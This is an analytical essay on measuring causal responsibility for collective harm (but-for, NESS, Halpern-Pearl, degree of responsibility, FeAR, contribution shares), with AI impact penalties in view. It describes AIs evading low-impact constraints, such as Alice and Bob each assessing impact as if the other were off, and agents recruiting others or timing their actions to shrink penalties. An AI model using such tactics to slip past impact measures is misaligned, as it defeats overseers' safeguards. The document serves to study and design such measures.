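Sardianos and colleagues propose a measure of this mismatch. They take the joint harm, which is the harm that would disappear if all the agents were absent, subtract the sum of the agents' separate effects, and divide the result by the joint harm. The measure is 0 for harm that grows linearly, −0.99 for the message board and about 0.5 for the square-root curve. At the well, it is 1 when 100 agents draw and −59 when 60 do. A value near 1 means that the group caused harm for which no single member was necessary. Sardianos and colleagues want investigators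 to look for this, because someone could spread a harmful task over many interchangeable agents so that none of them appears to matter.

However, the figure describes the group and does not divide the harm among its members. It can also hide differences between cases. The figure is 0 for the river with an 80 kg threshold, as it is for a harm that grows linearly, even though in the river case one company receives the whole score and the other none. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the figure behaves when some contributions are redundant and others necessary.

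### Two agents that block a third

Researchers have encountered the same zero while building practical measures. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) presents FeAR, a metric for how much one agent's movement reduces another's options where vehicles, robots and people share space.

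An option here is an acceleration, of a given strength and direction, that the affected agent could keep up for a short time without a collision. The researchers count the agent's options when everyone moves as they really did. Then they replace one other agent's movement with the movement people would normally expect, keep everyone else's the same, and count again. FeAR is the share of options in the second count that are lost in the first. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves the pedestrian with 30% fewer options, the robot scores 0.3 towards that pedestrian. An agent that makes room for someone else gets a negative score.

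The baseline is therefore expected behaviour instead of inaction. George and colleagues chose it because everyone on a road is always doing something, and stopping dead in a fast lane can itself cause harm. This deals with the problem of the car on the winding road, but not with redundancy.

In one simulation, an agent stands still between two others, which both accelerate towards it from a standstill. It has no way to avoid a collision. If one of the approaching agents had stayed where it was, the other would still have left the middle agent with no options. The middle agent has zero options in both the real and the imagined case, so that approaching agent scores 0. The other also scores 0, by the same reasoning.

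George and colleagues state that their metric fails in such cases and that measures of group responsibility should be used instead. They also calculate how many options the middle agent has left compared with a situation in which everyone else behaved as expected. That figure is also 0, but here it means that the other two agents together removed all of the middle agent's options. It measures their joint effect but doesn't show how much of it is due to each agent.

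By contrast, partial blocking by others can raise an agent's score. FeAR is the share of otherwise available options that the agent removes, so the agent scores higher if obstacles or other agents have already removed many of the rest. As others close in on a pedestrian, a robot's score for blocking the pedestrian's last escape route can rise towards 1. Once the others block that route too, the robot's score drops to 0.

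### Two AIs and a laser

All these calculations hold the other agents' behavior roughly fixed. Armstrong and Levinstein describe what can happen when an AI instead evaluates its impact as though another AI were switched off.

An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, since saving the planet is a very large impact. So the designers build two, called Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate but evaluates its output only in possible worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no vertical coordinate and misses, so Alice's output has a low impact. Bob calculates the vertical coordinate and evaluates its output only in worlds where Alice is off. Both are in fact on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

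Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a trick for getting a large, desirable effect from AIs that avoid large effects, but the same arrangement would also allow an unwanted one. The effect is not overdetermined, because the laser needs both coordinates. An ordinary but-for test, with the other AI left on, would attribute the whole effect to Alice and also to Bob. They count as low-impact only because each one's calculation leaves the other out.

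Applying both ways of treating the other party to the river gives nearly opposite results:

| Threshold | A's score, B still dumps | B's score, A still dumps | A's score, B absent | B's score, A absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | *H* | *H* | 0 | 0 |
| 80 kg | *H* | 0 | *H* | 0 |
| 50 kg | 0 | 0 | *H* | *H* |

If we leave the other company out, we detect the harm that the usual test misses at 50 kg, but we miss the harm at 120 kg. Neither method works for the aquifer, because one agent's draw makes no difference when the other 99 also draw and is harmless when none of them do. An agent's measured impact is above zero only if we imagine exactly 59 others drawing, which is neither what happened nor an obvious default.

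Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce, though they call this a patch for one problem, not a general solution. It might stop AIs from deliberately combining their efforts. But agents sharing a well could still drain it if indifference means that each judges its own draw as though the others weren't there.

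### Describing the outcome more finely

Someone could still defend the but-for test as Bunzl did with the two rocks, by arguing that the zeros come from a crude description of the outcome. If a designer records the water level instead of whether the well works, the level is one unit lower after 100 draws than after 99, so no agent's score is zero.

Taken to its limit, this approach counts everything an AI does or doesn't do as having an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that any choice the AI makes leaves particles in different places, and that these differences grow over time. Naiff and Goel add that lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds and so change who is born. The size of a physical change also doesn't indicate how much it matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the orbits of the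 planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, that shift would be a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

Designers therefore describe outcomes coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein would track a huge number of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if these match. Naiff and Goel argue that the variables must reflect what people care about. So the defence depends on whether people care how far the water is below the level at which the well fails.

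If they care only about whether the well works, the missing unit is a real difference but not a harm. The tenth agent to draw from a healthy well also lowers the water by one unit. A score based on the water level is the same in both cases, so it can't measure the damage. The designer could set the score at *H*/100 per unit, so that the scores of 100 agents sum to *H*. But then ten agents who did no damage would be assigned a tenth of *H* between them. The score would also depend only on how much each agent drew, so the comparison with a world without that agent would add nothing.

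Now suppose that a lower water level does additional harm because the well takes longer to recover. Let the failure count as a harm of 1,000, and let each unit drawn beyond the sixtieth add 1. The total harm from 100 draws is 1,040. Each agent scores 1, which is the harm from the extra delay its draw caused, and the scores sum to 100. This finer description correctly includes a small harm that the yes-or-no version left out, but no agent's score includes any of the harm from the failure itself, which is nearly all of the total.

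A more specific description of a harm can also make an agent look more able to prevent it than it was. In the factories and lakes example from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, two of the three factories dump their waste in Lake B and kill its fish. If the harm is "the fish in Lake B died", either factory could have prevented it by using its other lake. If the harm is "the fish in some lake died", neither could have been sure of preventing it, because the other two factories might both have dumped in the same lake. An agent penalized only for dead fish in Lake B could avoid the penalty by dumping its waste in another lake and putting the fish there at risk.

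## Membership in a sufficient group and degrees of responsibility

The but-for test gives an agent at the well a score of zero because it keeps the other 99 agents' actions fixed. Other tests also remove the agent's act, but they vary the facts about the other agents. An act satisfies these tests if it was needed within some smaller group, or if it would have been needed had some of the others acted differently.

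### Two tests that count redundant causes

One such test is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholars Hart and Honoré described it, and another legal scholar, R. W. Wright, worked it out in detail. As Halpern states it, an act causes a harm if it belongs to a set of actual events that were together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without that act.

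When two rocks hit a window together, each is sufficient to break it, so each is a cause. At the well, any 60 draws are sufficient for the failure but 59 are not. Each of the 100 draws belongs to such a group of 60, so all of them are causes.

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) turns the test into a logic program that an automated agent could use to judge its own actions. In the paper's example, automated agents run two factories, one making speakers and the other medicines. Either factory's waste is enough to cut off a village's drinking water. If both start production at the same time, both are causes. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only its waste is the cause, because the medicine factory's comes too late.

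The NESS test depends heavily on the word "sufficient", which Halpern thinks Wright never defined. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answered that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and by then she was already dead. Halpern replies that Pamela dies either way once she has drunk the tea, so the extra condition does not make the set any more sufficient. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, such as the lack of an antidote. The well case avoids this problem because the threshold is given. After a real server outage, an investigator would have to establish which groups of requests would have been enough to cause it.

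Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl instead defined causation so that an act can be a cause if the harm would have depended on it under some contingency, meaning some change to the other facts. If the second rock had never been thrown, the shattering would have depended on the first. If 40 of the other agents at the well had abstained, exactly 60 draws would have remained, and the failure would have depended on each of them.

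Without a restriction, this test would count too many acts as causes. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, Billy's throw would count as a cause because it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that the act still produce the outcome under the contingency even when we restore facts about what actually happened. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

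### Which contingencies count

The equations alone do not determine which contingencies are reasonable. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, although the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The drinker would die only if the coffee contained poison and no antidote, so either the assassin's restraint or the antidote is enough for survival. The equations are the same as for the two rocks, yet most people would deny that the antidote saved the drinker.

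Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and to use only contingencies that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. This also handles an example in which a hospital has 100 doctors, only one of them is assigned to a patient, and the patient stays ill because none of them treats him. Any of the 100 could have cured him, so all 100 omissions would be causes without the ranking, but with it only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause.

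In the well case, ranking situations by normality could again give every agent zero responsibility. If agents normally draw water, a situation in which 41 of them abstain is less normal than what happened, so we could not use it to test for causation, and no agent would be a cause. If a rule forbids drawing water, abstaining is normal and every agent is a cause again. Halpern counts moral rules and conventions as part of what makes behaviour normal, so a measure of responsibility based on this ranking would partly reflect what the agents ought to have done.

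In 2015, Halpern changed the definition to rule out such far-fetched contingencies. The modified version lets us hold other facts at their actual values but never change them. Neither rock is a cause by itself, because the window still breaks if we remove only that rock, whatever else we hold fixed. The two rocks together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". At the well, any 41 draws form a cause, since removing 41 leaves 59, which is too few to ruin the well, while removing fewer leaves enough. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such sets, and each agent belongs to 41% of them.

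Halpern sees an advantage in this. If a forest fire needed both lightning and a dropped match, each is a cause, but if either would have been enough, each is only part of a cause. Under the earlier definitions, each is a cause in both cases.

However, the modified definition's verdict depends on which details the modeller includes. Suppose the model records whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both together. We can then hold fixed the fact that neither started it alone. Under that condition, removing either one prevents the fire, so each becomes a full cause. If the model records only whether the match started the fire alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern defends this dependence by arguing that a model should contain what we care about. But it would allow someone investigating two AI agents to clear either of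 them by choosing which detail to record.

### The group or its members

Schaffer gives four arguments for counting each rock as a cause.

Schaffer's first argument is that each rock does everything we expect of a cause. Someone who knows that one rock was thrown can predict that the window will break and can cite that rock to explain why it broke. Throwing the rock harder would have changed how the window broke. A judge would also reject one vandal's plea that the other's rock would have broken the window anyway. Schaffer's second argument is that an unbroken physical process leads from each throw to the shattering, whereas Billy's late rock never reaches an intact bottle.

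Third, Schaffer asks collectivists, who hold that only the two rocks together are a cause, what one rock contributes. If it contributes nothing, it is a mystery how two such rocks break a window. If it contributes part of the force, that part was enough to break the window by itself, so it is hard to see why the rock isn't a cause.

The last argument concerns language. People tend to think of separate causes when a case is described as nine riflemen shooting, but of one cause when it is described as a firing squad shooting. Schaffer explains the single-cause reaction by our habit of picking out the cause under discussion and ignoring the rest, and thinks collectivists have no similar explanation for the separate-causes reaction.

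These arguments are weaker in the well case, because a single draw could not have ruined the well alone, and nobody could have predicted the failure from it. Still, if each draw contributed nothing, it would be just as mysterious how a hundred of them emptied the well. Each draw also removed a unit of water. So the arguments give good reason to count every draw as a contribution, but less reason to give it the same status as a rock that could have broken the window by itself.

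The philosopher D. H. Mellor defended collectivism by arguing that a cause must make its effect more probable. Either rock already makes the shattering certain, so the other does not make it more probable. Schaffer answers with the example of a weak vandal whose throw stops a stronger one from throwing. The weak throw lowers the chance that the window will break, but if the window does break, that throw is plainly the cause.

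In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther object that if only the two throws together are a cause, each thrower could truthfully tell a court that their own throw made no difference. They also quote the philosopher Stephen Yablo's puzzle that the cause can't be both throws, since one alone would have broken the window, and that "one throw or the other" is hardly an event at all.

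In AI research, group responsibility is a practical counterpart to collectivism. Jiang and Naumov call it the main alternative to their own approach. Factories that could not guarantee the fish's survival alone can guarantee it by holding back together. In the well example, the smallest group that could have guaranteed the water supply has 41 members, the same number as in Halpern's modified definition.

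A third position is that there is no definite answer. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, imagines two star players on different teams, both of which lose the championship to a third. If the stars had been team-mates, their team would have won, but nothing settles which of the two teams that would have been. Their playing apart was a cause of the fact that both teams lost. Swanson argues that it is indeterminate whether it caused either particular team's loss, and extends this view to symmetric overdetermination. A designer who accepted this view could not base an agent's penalty on whether that agent caused the harm, because there would be no fact of the matter.

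### The degree of responsibility

A designer needs a number, and Chockler and Halpern supply one in *Responsibility and blame*. If an act is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise the degree is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the act. They base this on the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition, under which each rock is a cause by itself.

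In the election won 6 to 5, *k* is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In an 11 to 0 win, five other voters must switch sides before one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When two rocks hit a window together, one must be absent before the other determines whether the window breaks, so each rock's degree is 1/2.

In the aquifer case, 40 other agents must abstain before one agent's draw is pivotal, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/41. The disagreement about parts and wholes doesn't change this result, because an agent that supplies one of the 41 draws in a cause also gets 1/41. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adapts the degree of responsibility to groups of agents that each take several actions. In that version, it depends on the size of the causes an agent takes part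 in, how many other facts must change, and how much of the cause consists of the agent's own actions.

When *n* agents draw and *n* is at least 60, each has degree 1/(*n* − 59):

| Agents drawing | Others who must abstain | Degree of each agent that drew | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | no harm occurs | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 61 | 1 | 1/2 | 30.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 1/11 | about 6.4 |
| 100 | 40 | 1/41 | about 2.4 |

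As more agents draw, the degree now falls gradually instead of dropping from 1 to 0 with a single extra agent, and it never reaches zero while the harm occurs. But the degrees do not add up to 1 or any other fixed total, because each measures how far one agent was from being pivotal. Halpern warns that the degree does not behave like a probability.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They also use the score to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a program must reach a certain condition at least once and does so in three separate states, each state has degree 1/3, and the program would still pass if any two of them failed. The 1/41 at the well can be read the same way, because the failure would have happened even if any 40 agents had abstained. Engineers want such redundancy in a safety system,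 but when the outcome is harmful, it means that no small group could have prevented the damage.

The degree of responsibility is easy to compute at the well because all the draws are alike. In general, computing it requires searching through combinations of changes for the smallest one that works. Chockler and Halpern proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method for solving it is known.

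### Unequal contributions

In the two-polluter case, where company A dumps 100 kg and company B dumps 60 kg, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the threshold is 120 kg. If the threshold is 50 kg, each has a degree of 1/2, because each is pivotal only if the other holds back.

With a threshold of 80 kg, A's degree of responsibility is 1, because the fish would have lived without its load. B's degree depends on what else A could have done. If A could only dump all 100 kg or nothing, B's degree is 0, because the fish die anyway with A's load, and B's 60 kg is too little without it. If A could also have dumped 50 kg, the fish would in that case have died with B's load and lived without it. B's degree is then 1/2, because one change is enough to make B pivotal.

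Halpern accepts this dependence. In a similar case, one defendant releases 15 units of waste, another releases 13, and 14 units are enough to cause the damage. If the first defendant had only an on-off switch, Halpern thinks it reasonable to consider only 0 and 15. If the first defendant could control the amount, the model should include intermediate values, and the second defendant becomes a cause.

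In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a deadly dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's modified definition, Jane's act is not part of a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given nothing, but it is if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn finds this strange and sees no reason why the status of Jane's act should depend on options that Julie never took.

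In the river example, suppose A could have cut its load to 50 kg but no further. At a threshold of 80 kg, A could no longer have saved the fish alone, because its 50 kg and B's 60 kg would still exceed the threshold. A's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2, and B's becomes 1/2, although both companies dumped the same amounts as before. Oddly, a company could therefore reduce its measured responsibility by installing a pump that it cannot turn off completely.

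Dyrkolbotn and Halpern also disagree about how the NESS test treats the smaller contributor. Dyrkolbotn says the test excludes Jane, because any sufficient set that includes her must also include Julie's whole dose, which is sufficient without her. Halpern says the 13-unit defendant can be a necessary member of a sufficient set if the first defendant could have released 4 units. The first defendant released more than 4 units, so the answer depends on whether part of a larger contribution can count as an event that actually happened.

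Dyrkolbotn would treat every causal contribution as a cause. If we exclude Jane when she gives 1% of a dose but include her when she gives 99%, we need a dividing line, and any line seems arbitrary. Counting both as contributions avoids drawing a line, but leaves open how large a part to assign to each.

The degree of responsibility doesn't measure how much each person contributed either. It counts how many other people would have to change what they did before that person's action became decisive, and ignores the size of each contribution. In another of Halpern's examples, one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If voters can split their blocs, the larger voter has degree 1 and the smaller has degree 1/2. The smaller voter would still have degree 1/2 with a single vote beside a bloc of 1,000, because one change, an even split of the 1,000, would make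 that vote decisive.

Chockler and Halpern propose giving each act a weight. An act's degree of responsibility is then its weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the lightest set of changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. If we use votes as weights, the single voter's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/1,001. The table applies the same idea to the river, with A's degree first and B's second in each cell.

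| Threshold | All or nothing | Partial loads possible | Partial loads possible, weighted by kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 80 kg | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1/2 | 1 and 0.375 |
| 50 kg | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.625 and 0.375 |

At 50 kg, the weighted degrees of responsibility match the companies' shares of the total pollution. At 120 kg, the weights have no effect because each load is already pivotal.

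This creates a problem for the porch example that Chockler and Halpern use to motivate the weights, in which two people put loads of 900 and 100 pounds on a porch that can bear 999. They say that each person has degree of responsibility 1/2, but this seems to be a slip. The porch would have held if either load had been removed, so each person's degree is 1, with or without weights. The weights would matter only if the porch were so weak that either load alone would have broken it, in which case the degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

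Halpern mentions two more alternatives. One is to let the degree fall exponentially, as 1/2ᵏ. At the well, this would give each agent about a trillionth, which is practically zero again. The other is to use the share of possible changes that make an act pivotal. With blocs of 8 and 3 votes, the larger voter could have voted in eight other ways, three of which would have made the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree is 3/8. With one vote beside a bloc of 1,000, it would be 1/1,000. At the river with a threshold of 80 kg, if A could have dumped any whole number of kilograms up to 100, 60 of its 100 alternatives would make B pivotal, so B's degree would be 0.6. But this makes B's degree depend even more on options that A never took.

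A strange result comes from an election example that Halpern credits to Jonathan Livengood, in which a candidate wins 17 to 2. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, the two votes against the winner are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who receives no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the winner would have led that candidate 9 to 8, and one opponent's switch to the third candidate would then have produced a tie. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each opponent has a degree of responsibility of 1/9, only slightly less than the 1/8 for each of the winner's own supporters. The modified definition does not count the opponents' votes as causes.

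### How people assign responsibility

A measure could be worth using despite these oddities if it matched how people judge responsibility. Halpern cites Gerstenberg and Lagnado's experimental study *Spreading the blame* (2010) as some evidence that people use something like Chockler and Halpern's procedure. In *Finding fault* (2012), Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued that people consider both how many changes are needed to make someone pivotal and how many different ways there are to do so.

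A variation on the river case shows how these two accounts can differ. Suppose three companies dump 70, 50 and 20 kg, each could only have dumped everything or nothing, and the fish die at 60 kg. No company is pivotal, but each could be made pivotal by changing one other company's choice, so each has degree 1/2. The largest polluter would be pivotal if either of the others had held back, while each of the smaller two would be pivotal only if the largest had. Someone who counts only how many changes are needed to make a company pivotal would hold all three equally responsible, while someone who also counts the different ways to make it pivotal would blame the largest most.

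At the well, every agent becomes pivotal in the same number of ways, so neither account would distinguish between them. Halpern thinks that accommodating the second finding would take only a small change to the formula, and that further experiments are needed to see whether the result suits the law. Even a perfect match with human judgement would only show that the measure describes blame well. A designer would still need to know how an agent behaves when its reward depends on that measure.

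### The degree as an impact penalty

The degree of responsibility has no unit and does not depend on the size of the harm. It is 1/41 whether the failed well served a garden or a city, and a degree of 1/2 for a rock does not mean that the rock broke half the window. To use the degree as an impact measure, a designer would have to multiply it by the harm, *H*. Each of the 100 agents would then receive *H*/41, and the group's total would be about 2.4*H*. If exactly 60 agents drew, the total would be 60*H*, as it is under the but-for test.

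The penalty can still deter agents even though it charges too much in total. Raising its strength, *β*, now has an effect because no drawer's score is zero. Suppose a unit of water is worth *w* to an agent. When the well fails, an agent that drew is charged at least *βH*/41, because its degree of responsibility is lowest when all 100 draw, and an agent that abstained is charged nothing. If the designer sets *β* above 41*w*/*H*, no agent that correctly predicts the others' draws will join them in ruining the well. Up to 59 agents can still draw without a penalty, since no harm occurs.

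This depends on knowing how many agents there could be. With 1,000 agents at the same well, each would have degree 1/941, so *β* would have to be about 23 times as large. Each agent must also predict how many others will draw. An unsure agent could average its degree over the numbers it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame.

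The penalty would also give an agent that intends to draw a reason to recruit others once the harm looked certain. If 60 agents are drawing and one of them persuades another to join, every drawer's charge falls from *βH* to *βH*/2, though the well fails either way. If each extra unit also slowed the well's recovery, recruiting would make the harm worse while lowering the penalty for everyone already involved.

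Describing the outcome more precisely, as "the well failed after 100 draws", would remove this incentive, because every agent would then have degree 1. But the group would be held responsible for a total of 100*H*, and the number would no longer show whether one agent could have prevented the harm or it would have happened even if 40 agents had abstained.

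## Causal production and shares by amount contributed

Production concerns what an act actually did, whereas the but-for test and the degree of responsibility both rely on imagining that something went differently. In the two-polluter case, pollutant from both companies spread through the river and poisoned the fish, however little would have been enough. Both companies clearly took part, but determining how large a part each played requires a further rule.

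### How production differs from dependence

Hall characterises production by three principles. Production is transitive, so if one event produces a second and the second produces a third, the first produces the third. It is local, meaning that an unbroken chain of events through space and time links the cause to the effect. It is also intrinsic, meaning that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is happening nearby.

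Dependence can violate all three principles. In one of Hall's stories, Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot hundreds of miles away who would otherwise have shot Suzy down, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no chain of events runs from the shot to the bombs. The dependence holds only because of facts elsewhere, such as the orders the enemy pilot would have received. Dependence is also not transitive. Billy would not have fired if the enemy pilot's alarm clock had failed that morning, but it would be absurd to say the alarm clock helped cause the bombing.

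The third principle explains why each overdetermining cause counts regardless of the others. If Suzy's rock alone hits a window, it produces the break. If Billy's rock hits at the same moment, Suzy's still flies and strikes almost exactly as it would have without his, so it still produces the break. By the same reasoning, Billy's rock does too.

Hall also uses an example from Yablo that answers those who, like Bunzl, hope to find some fine detail that depends on each throw. Billy throws a "smart rock" with a computer and an engine, programmed to ensure that a bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the smart rock never intervenes. Her throw shatters the bottle, even though it makes no difference to any detail of the shattering.

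Hall tentatively defines production by starting with simple cases. A set of events is minimally sufficient for an effect if those events would have brought it about with nothing else happening at the time, and no smaller part of the set would have. In a simple case, only one such set exists at each moment before the effect, and tracing the effect back step by step leads to the members of these sets. Those members are the effect's producers. In a messier case, an event is a producer if it belongs to a sequence that closely matches a simple case.

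At a threshold of 50 kg, both companies pass this test because either load alone would have killed the fish. At 120 kg, the simple case, the fish die only if both loads are present, so both companies pass again. At 80 kg, A's load is sufficient alone, and B's counts only if we divide A's load into smaller events, so that 20 kg of it and B's 60 kg form a minimally sufficient set. Under the informal idea of production, B's load counts without this step because its pollutant also reached the fish.

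### From a yes or no to a share

Production tells us whether an act helped to bring about the harm. To turn that into a number, a designer could divide the harm in proportion to what each agent contributed. If agent *i* contributes *c*ᵢ and the total is *T*, its share is

*c*ᵢ / *T*

and its part of the harm is this share multiplied by *H*. In the two-polluter case, A's share is 100/160, or 62.5%, and B's is 60/160, or 37.5%, at every threshold that the total reaches. In the aquifer case, each of the 100 agents has a share of 1%.

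These shares always add up to the whole harm. They do not depend on what other amounts A could have dumped, and replacing A with 100 agents that dump 1 kg each leaves the combined share at 62.5%. Adding another agent to a well that would fail anyway still lowers everyone's share, but only slightly. When the number of draws rises from 60 to 61, each share falls from 1/60 to 1/61, whereas the degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2.

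A penalty based on these shares can deter agents from ruining the well. An agent that draws water faces a penalty of at least *βH*/100 when the well fails, which exceeds the value *w* of a unit of water if *β* is greater than 100*w*/*H*. A penalty based on the degree of responsibility required *β* to be greater than only 41*w*/*H*.

However, an agent cannot tell from the shares whether abstaining would help. Hall argues that dependence is the relation that matters for decisions. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it is certain to win if you sit out but will probably lose if you play. You could help to produce a win only by playing, yet you should obviously sit out. Hall allows that people may also care about whether they helped to produce an outcome, and a penalty on shares would in effect give an agent that concern. If 99 others were certain to ruin a well, the agent would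 give up its water without saving the well.

The rule also needs a unit in which contributions add up. Kilograms work for a single pollutant but not for a mix of different poisons. Counting requests to a server may not work either, because some requests may take much more work to answer than others. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent posted login details and others used the access to copy files, and it is hard to see what unit could measure both kinds of contribution.

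### Kaiserman's degrees of contribution

Some lawyers deny that causes come in degrees, because an event either was a cause or wasn't. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, agrees that causation is all or nothing but argues that one cause can contribute more than another. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, neither surrounds it alone, and the tree is either surrounded or it isn't. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributes more to surrounding it. In the same way, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm can cause a crash together, with the drunkenness contributing more.

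Kaiserman distinguishes this from causing a larger part of a harm. If one firm breaks a £100 contract with you and another breaks a £400 contract, each causes a separate part of your £500 loss. A fish's death can't be divided into parts in this way. A contributed 62.5% of the pollutant, but it takes a further argument to show that A should bear 62.5% of the responsibility for the deaths.

Kaiserman's own measure uses probabilities instead of amounts. If a group of events together caused an effect *E* and none of them was redundant within the group, the contribution of event *C*ᵢ is

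*P*(*E* | *C*ᵢ) / Σ *P*(*E* | *C*ⱼ)

An event's contribution is the chance of the effect given that event, divided by the sum of these chances for every event in the group. An event contributes more if it came closer to making the effect certain by itself.

For example, a committee votes unanimously not to replace dangerous equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes, three other members have one each, and three votes are enough. Suppose each person was equally likely to vote either way. In the group of the chair and one other member, the chair's contribution is about 0.58 and the other member's is about 0.42. Dividing by votes would give 0.67 and 0.33. If the rest of the committee tends to follow that member's lead, the member's contribution rises to 0.51, but dividing by votes would still give 0.33 because it ignores this influence.

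The table applies both measures to the river, with A's figure first. It assumes that each company dumps either its whole load or nothing, with equal probability.

| Threshold | Share by amount | Kaiserman's degree |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 62.5% and 37.5% | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 80 kg | 62.5% and 37.5% | 1 and 0 |
| 50 kg | 62.5% and 37.5% | 1 and 1 |

If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, they die only if both companies dump, so A's larger load contributes no more to their deaths than B's does. If it takes 80 kg, A alone causes the deaths. If it takes 50 kg, there are two complete causes, one for each company, and each company contributes fully to its own.

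The figures at 120 kg also depend on how often A and B dump. If A dumps on 90% of days and B on 30%, independently of each other, the fish have a 30% chance of dying when A dumps and a 90% chance when B does. A's degree is then 0.25 and B's is 0.75, so the more frequent polluter gets the smaller share.

At the well, any 60 draws form a complete cause, and each agent has a degree of 1/60 in every such group it belongs to. If each of the hundred agents were assigned 1/60 of the harm, their shares would total about 1.67*H*.

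Kaiserman thinks people should pay damages in proportion to their contribution. Suppose two firms negligently start small fires that would each have fizzled out, but the fires merge and burn down a house. A firm whose degree of contribution was 0.4 should pay 40% of the loss. If both fires were large enough to destroy the house alone, each firm caused the whole damage and is fully liable, so the account does not divide responsibility in such cases. Kaiserman therefore gives a good defence of graded contribution, but not of shares by amount.

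### Late contributions

So far, all the contributions have arrived together. When they arrive one after another, some may come too late to have any effect. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) discusses a story by the philosophers Barry and Øverland in which 51 people each shovel a load of garden waste into a lake. Forty loads are enough to flood an island and drown a man called Robinson. If they take turns, the first forty loads drown Robinson and the last eleven contribute nothing. If they all shovel at once, part of every load helps to raise the water, so all 51 contribute.

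This makes shares by amount very sensitive to timing. Suppose the fish die as soon as the total reaches the threshold, and we count only the pollutant in the river by then. The table gives A's share first.

| Threshold | Both at once | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 62.5% and 37.5% | 83.3% and 16.7% | 50% and 50% |
| 80 kg | 62.5% and 37.5% | 100% and 0% | 25% and 75% |
| 50 kg | 62.5% and 37.5% | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% |

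If the fish die at 80 kg and B discharges first, the river contains all of B's load and only 20 kg of A's when they die, so B's share is 75%. If B waits until A has finished, B's share is zero. A company could therefore avoid a penalty by waiting until its neighbour's discharge has killed the fish.

Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, build timing into a formal definition of cause. Under their definition, Billy's throw is not a cause because his rock arrives after the bottle has shattered. They object that Halpern and Pearl hold fixed the fact that his rock did not hit the bottle but ignore why it did not.

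An automated system could apply a rule like this to the times in its logs, but the result might depend on how precise those times are. A log that records draws to the nearest hour may make 100 of them look simultaneous, while one that records them to the millisecond might make it appear that the first 60 ruined the well and the other 40 did nothing. It would make more sense to judge whether contributions are simultaneous by how quickly they take effect. If a pollutant takes a day to mix and reach the fish, loads dumped a minute apart act together.

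An agent often won't know whether it will be early or late. Barry and Øverland therefore base the reason to abstain on the possibility of being among those who bring about the harm. If the 51 people shovel in a random order, each has a 40/51, or 78%, chance of being one of the first forty. *Individual contributions to collective harm* objects that someone who knew they would be late would have no such reason to hold back, although joining in can still seem wrong. That may be a good objection to a theory of wrongdoing, but it has little force against a measure of impact, because a load added after Robinson has drowned did not help to drown him.

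### Trace amounts

Contributions that seem too small to matter also count as production. If a third company spills one gram of the same pollutant and some of it reaches the fish, that company is a producer along with A and B. Dividing by amount makes this less troubling, because the third company's share is one gram out of 160.001 kg, or about 0.0006%.

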